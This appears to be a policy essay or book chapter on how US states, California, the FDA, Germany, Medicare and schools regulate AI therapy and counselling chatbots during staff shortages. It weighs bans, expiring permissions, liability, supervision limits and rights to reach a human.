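Safety rules hold up best during a staff shortage when the company selling the AI has to do the extra work. Rules that require more counsellors, nurses or teachers tend to weaken while those workers are scarce, because officials suspend the rules or managers comply only on paper. Bans on AI therapy need few staff to enforce, but they remove products built for therapy, including some that clinicians monitor, and leave general chatbots available.

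A rule is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes by taking help away, and if it still works when services are short of staff. American states have tried the widest range of rules for AI counselling.

### State bans on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI alone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, including online. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Capitol Fax's *It’s a law* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Bob Morgan, as saying that people in crisis had unknowingly turned to AI and "were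 pushed toward dangerous, even lethal, behaviors".

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is aimed more directly at software companies. They may not suggest that an AI is a therapist, or offer one "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks. Public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. Fines go up to $15,000 per violation. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV) writes that it "led the charge" for the law. Social workers know the risks, but they also had an interest in the outcome because they compete with AI counsellors.

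Counts of state laws on AI therapy differ because the laws do different things. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. Moen leaves out Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which allows AI therapy.

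| State | Main rule | Fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with limits on how they use AI | Up to $10,000 |
| Rhode Island, Vermont | Similar to Illinois | Varies |
| Nevada | No AI built to provide mental health care or presented as a therapist | Up to $15,000 |
| Tennessee | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
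| Utah | Chatbots allowed if they disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information | Up to $2,500 |

Only four of Moen's six states ban AI therapy itself. Moen also found twelve laws in eleven states that cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. These laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services.

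### Do bans push people to general chatbots?

The Illinois and Nevada laws both exempt self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so general chatbots probably fall outside both bans as long as their makers don't present them as therapists. A person in Chicago who can't find a counsellor can still confide in ChatGPT, but can't use an app designed to provide therapy.

Some companies responded as critics of the bans predicted. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the maker of Ash, the emotional-support chatbot described earlier, had blocked users in Illinois. Another company, Earkick, kept its app available but stopped calling it a therapist. The law may have corrected Earkick's misleading label without changing the service.

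The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. That assumes something trials have shown for few products and only over short periods. The objection is stronger for products with human supervision. Staff read the messages in the Therabot trial, but an Illinois clinician who ran the same service for clients would break the law, because the AI would talk to them directly. Neither state exempts products that the FDA has authorised.

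No published study seems to compare chatbot use in Illinois or Nevada before and after the bans. The closest evidence comes from Italy, whose privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around such blocks. Programmers know more about these tools than most people, but users in Illinois don't need them because the general chatbots are still available there.

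If a ban on a therapy app leads users to switch to a general chatbot, whether switching harms them depends on how the two compare. In the small ChatMind trial, the therapy app reduced symptoms no more than ChatGPT did, so some users may lose nothing. But suppose a therapy app does 10 units of net harm a year to its 1,000 users, and a general chatbot would do 15. A ban then helps only if fewer than two-thirds of the users switch. If the app does more good than harm, a ban makes users worse off even if none of them switch, unless they can find a counsellor.

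Regulation can have the same effect without a ban. Woebot, an early therapy app with scripted replies, closed its service for about 1.5 million people in 2025. *SB 903* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the closure to the difficulty of getting FDA authorisation and to competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Woebot had sought authorisation that competitors making no medical claims didn't need.

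A ban on calling an AI a therapist has a much better balance of benefit and harm, because it prevents a specific deception and takes no help away from anyone. But it does little for people who already know they are talking to a machine, as most of the users interviewed in the studies described earlier did.

### Why California vetoed its bill

California came close to passing the most detailed of these laws, SB 903. As amended in July 2026, it would have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. It would have let AI hold therapeutic conversations with patients only if the FDA had approved the product for that use. The FDA has authorised no generative AI for mental health, so no product would have qualified at first. Employers that required or authorised clinicians to use an AI tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully.

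Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's SB 903, linked the danger of AI therapy products to a shortage of providers. His office's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), though Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4.

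Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he thought the restrictions were too broad and specifically objected to making professionals approve routine screening decisions. Hospital and doctors' associations had made the same complaint, telling the Assembly that the bill would restrict tools that "help direct patients to the right care at the right time". One of the bill's sponsors was the union that accuses Kaiser Permanente of letting software do this work badly.

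The screening rule would have used up scarce clinical time. If a clinic receives 1,000 questionnaires a week and a professional spends three minutes on each, the checks take 50 hours, about as much time as two full-time counsellors spend with clients. A narrower rule could require a professional to check every questionnaire whose answers mention self-harm and a random tenth of the rest. This would miss some errors but free most of the 50 hours for treatment.

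On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' judgement. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI, objecting that the state's labour commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards. As Nonalgorithmic points out, a right to judge is hard to use against a system the employer has bought and wants everyone to use. It is harder still when the queue is long, because a clinician who stops to disagree sees fewer patients.

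Newsom had vetoed another broad ban a year earlier. It would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that he supported the aim but found the restrictions too broad, as he did with SB 903.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. It proposes ranking each product by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that suggests exercises for a therapist to choose from would score low on independence, while a voice system that runs therapy sessions with depressed patients would score high on both measures. The paper also distinguishes tools that only inform from tools that direct somebody to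 act, and a tool that directs still counts as directing if it adds a line such as "talk to your doctor".

Products would go through laboratory tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. For a counselling chatbot, the first stage could use replayed conversations.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and device companies sent hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but argues that the FDA hasn't explained how to place a product on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also worries that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around them instead of reducing risk.

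It is reasonable to worry that a company could make its product look less independent than it is by promising that a clinician will review what it does. A shortage of clinicians adds to that worry, because if the clinician has 1,200 clients, the product is acting almost alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants regulators to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer", but regulators would also need to know how many minutes the reviewer has for each case.

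The letter makes a better point, which is that a system can err either by failing to send someone to a doctor or by sending someone who didn't need to go. An unnecessary appointment wastes an hour, and if the service has a long waiting list, it also delays a patient who may be more ill. An FDA test should therefore count both errors, though a missed suicide risk must weigh far more than an unnecessary appointment.

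Clinicians don't agree on how strict such rules should be. Psychologists and family therapists co-sponsored SB 903, while the California Medical Association opposed it unless legislators amended it.

### Permission that expires

Germany has the best working example of conditional approval. Since 2020 its public health insurers have paid for health apps on an official list, many of them for depression, anxiety or insomnia. A company with promising early data can get onto the list for 12 months while it runs a proper trial. If the company doesn't prove a benefit, the app comes off the list, although the regulator can extend the trial period to two years at most.

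So patients get access early, and the company has to produce the evidence. By the end of 2024, Germany had listed 68 apps, but only 12 had proved a benefit when they entered, according to the insurers' association. The regulator does enforce the deadline. M-sense, a migraine app, came off the list in 2022 after it failed to prove that it helped. The scheme's main weakness is its cost, because companies largely set their own prices in the first year, and insurers can pay for months of treatment that turns out not to work.

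Withdrawal is much slower when officials have to prove the case for it. In 2011 the FDA gave early approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the maker defended the drug, and the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. Doctors could keep prescribing it in the meantime, partly because pregnant women had no approved alternative.

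Shortages create the same pressure to extend temporary permissions. Officials have four times extended the emergency rules for prescribing controlled drugs online, mostly because patients had come to rely on them. Limiting the number of users during a trial would make it easier to end a service on time, since a clinic can find other help for 500 people but not for 50,000.

### Paying only for authorised tools

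A payer can require evidence without banning anything. In January 2025 Medicare introduced codes that let clinicians charge for digital mental health treatments. The FDA must have cleared or authorised the device, and the clinician must supply it as part of the patient's treatment. A separate code covers the time spent each month reviewing how the patient is doing. Medicare added software for attention deficit disorder in 2026.

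This rule works well on buyers who don't bear the harm themselves, such as insurers. It also rewards companies for getting authorised. Before the codes existed, Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for apps to treat addiction and insomnia, but too few insurers would pay for them, and it went bankrupt in 2023. Little public evidence exists so far on how many patients have been treated under the new codes. Medicare left the price of the device to its regional contractors, so companies can't easily predict their income.

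The codes don't protect someone who pays $20 a month for a general chatbot. Other payment schemes can also bypass them. Money from ACCESS, the Medicare scheme linked to the TEMPO pilot, can reach products that the FDA hasn't authorised. Because the codes require a clinician, an authorised app can't help a patient who has nobody to prescribe it.

### Liability and audits

Companies have an incentive to fix a dangerous product if they have to pay for the harm it does. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires procedures for handling suicidal remarks and lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child safety audits and lets a harmed child or a parent sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois and Nevada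 enforce their AI therapy laws through fines and, for clinicians in Nevada, professional discipline, but these laws don't give injured users a right to sue.

Two AI companies changed their products after being sued, and neither change required more counsellors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

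Fear of lawsuits can also produce caution that helps nobody. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty couldn't sue. Hospital spending on these patients was about 5 per cent lower than if they could have sued, with no measurable harm to their health. An AI company could protect itself by sending anyone who sounds sad to a crisis line. This costs the company nothing, but it fills the line with people who don't need it and may put off users who wanted someone to listen.

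A shortage also makes a lawsuit harder to win, because the company can argue that the person would otherwise have had no help. An audit avoids that problem because it tests how the system behaves before anyone is hurt. But auditors whose clients choose and pay them have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should choose the tests or check a sample of the audits.

### Limits on cases per supervisor

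No American state seems to limit how many AI counselling clients one clinician may supervise. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where some governments limit the number of patients per nurse. Queensland, in Australia, introduced a limit in 27 hospitals in 2016. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others and found that the odds of dying within 30 days of admission fell by 11 per cent where the limit applied, with no similar fall elsewhere. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost.

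California's older limits gave weaker results. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) found that hospitals hired more nurses but that the patient safety measures in the study didn't improve. Perhaps the hospitals added nurses where they made little difference, or the measures were too crude to show a benefit.

During the COVID-19 surge of December 2020, California let hospitals apply for quick waivers of its limits on patients per nurse. With a waiver, an intensive care nurse could have three patients instead of two. Refusing the waivers might have left patients with no nurse at all, so officials had little choice. But the example shows that a staffing limit can be waived just when staff are most overloaded.

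A limit on clients per AI supervisor is easier to keep than a limit on patients per nurse, because an AI service can stop accepting new clients, while a hospital can't send its patients home when a nurse is off sick. In the earlier example, a supervisor with 300 clients had time to read every session. At 60 an hour, this supervision raises the price of an AI session from 5 to 11. That is still far below the 100 for a human counsellor, so the obstacle is finding the supervisor rather than the added price.

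### A right to reach a human

California already requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and to explain how to contact a person. This helps patients who doubt the message, but it doesn't guarantee a quick reply. Callers to the eating disorders helpline, which was staffed by people, sometimes waited more than a week to hear back.

The American crisis line shows that money can make such a right work in practice. In 2022 the government gave the line a short number, 988, and greatly increased its funding. That August the line answered 152,000 more calls, texts and chats than in August 2021, and the average wait fell from about two and a half minutes to 42 seconds. A law that promises access to a human should set a maximum wait, as Spain did in December 2025 when it required large companies to answer 95 per cent of customers' calls within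 three minutes.

Having staff intervene in emergencies would add a modest cost. At the rate staff intervened in the Therabot trial, a million users would need about 260,000 interventions. If each took 20 minutes and staff cost 60 an hour, this would cost about 5 per user and require 58 full-time staff for a year. A real service would need more staff, because the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts and many users would just want to talk to someone.

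### What schools may buy

A school can refuse to buy an AI tutor until the company shows that pupils learn from it. American federal law already requires schools to spend some improvement grants on methods backed by evidence. But a correlational study can be enough, and for other federal money a plausible rationale is enough. England published safety standards for classroom AI and expanded them in January 2026 to cover pupils' thinking and emotional dependence as well as harmful content. The standards guide schools and suppliers but are not a licence.

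The Los Angeles school district signed a contract worth up to $6 million with a start-up called AllHere for a chatbot named Ed. Ed went live in March 2024, and AllHere collapsed within about three months. Prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors. Basic checks on AllHere's finances might have saved the district some money, but they would not have shown whether the chatbot helped pupils.

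The Turkish experiment suggests that schools should buy a tool only if the supplier can show how pupils who have used it do in an exam without it, compared with similar pupils who never had it. The harmful chatbot would have looked excellent if judged by pupils' scores while they were using it. One head teacher can't run that trial, but a ministry can pay for it once and share the result with every school. Pupils who have a teacher lose little by waiting for the result. Those with no maths teacher lose more, and their schools will be the keenest to buy before the result arrives. Pupils can also use a general chatbot at home, whatever the school decides.

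Nevada's ban on AI doing school counsellors' mental health work goes further than a purchasing rule because it stops a school from filling a vacant counselling post with software, as the helpline tried to do. But the law doesn't fund the post, so a school without a counsellor may offer pupils nothing. The law also requires the state's education department to write a policy for counsellors who use AI themselves, including a way to examine how accurate and effective the AI is. This could help overworked counsellors if the department has the staff to do it.

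### Rules that need staff or money

| Rule | What it needs to work | Likely weakness during a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No presenting AI as a therapist | A few investigators | People use the product under another name |
| No AI therapy | Counsellors for people who lose a product | They switch to general chatbots or go without |
| Permission that expires | A trial at the company's expense | Officials extend it because patients rely on the product |
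| Payment only for authorised tools | Clinicians to prescribe and review them | Other schemes pay for unauthorised tools |
| Liability and audits | Courts and independent auditors | Companies send too many people to crisis lines |
| Limits on cases per supervisor | Enough supervisors | Officials grant waivers |
| Right to reach a human | People to answer | Long waits |
| Evidence before schools buy | Central funding for trials | Schools without teachers buy first |

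Honest labelling, expiry dates and audits can start now because companies would do most of the work. The rules that protect people during use mostly depend on clinicians, so the measures that bring in more staff also make those rules enforceable.

A supervision limit needs few people, though. In the insurance example, 180 sessions a week were missing. Suppose one counsellor, who had been seeing 24 clients a week, starts supervising an AI service instead. That leaves 204 people without a human session, and the counsellor can read all their conversations, with room for 96 more people. If AI sessions are worth at least 12 per cent as much as human ones, the clients as a group are better off. The 24 who lose their counsellor would be worse off, but hiring one more person to supervise would let them keep their sessions.
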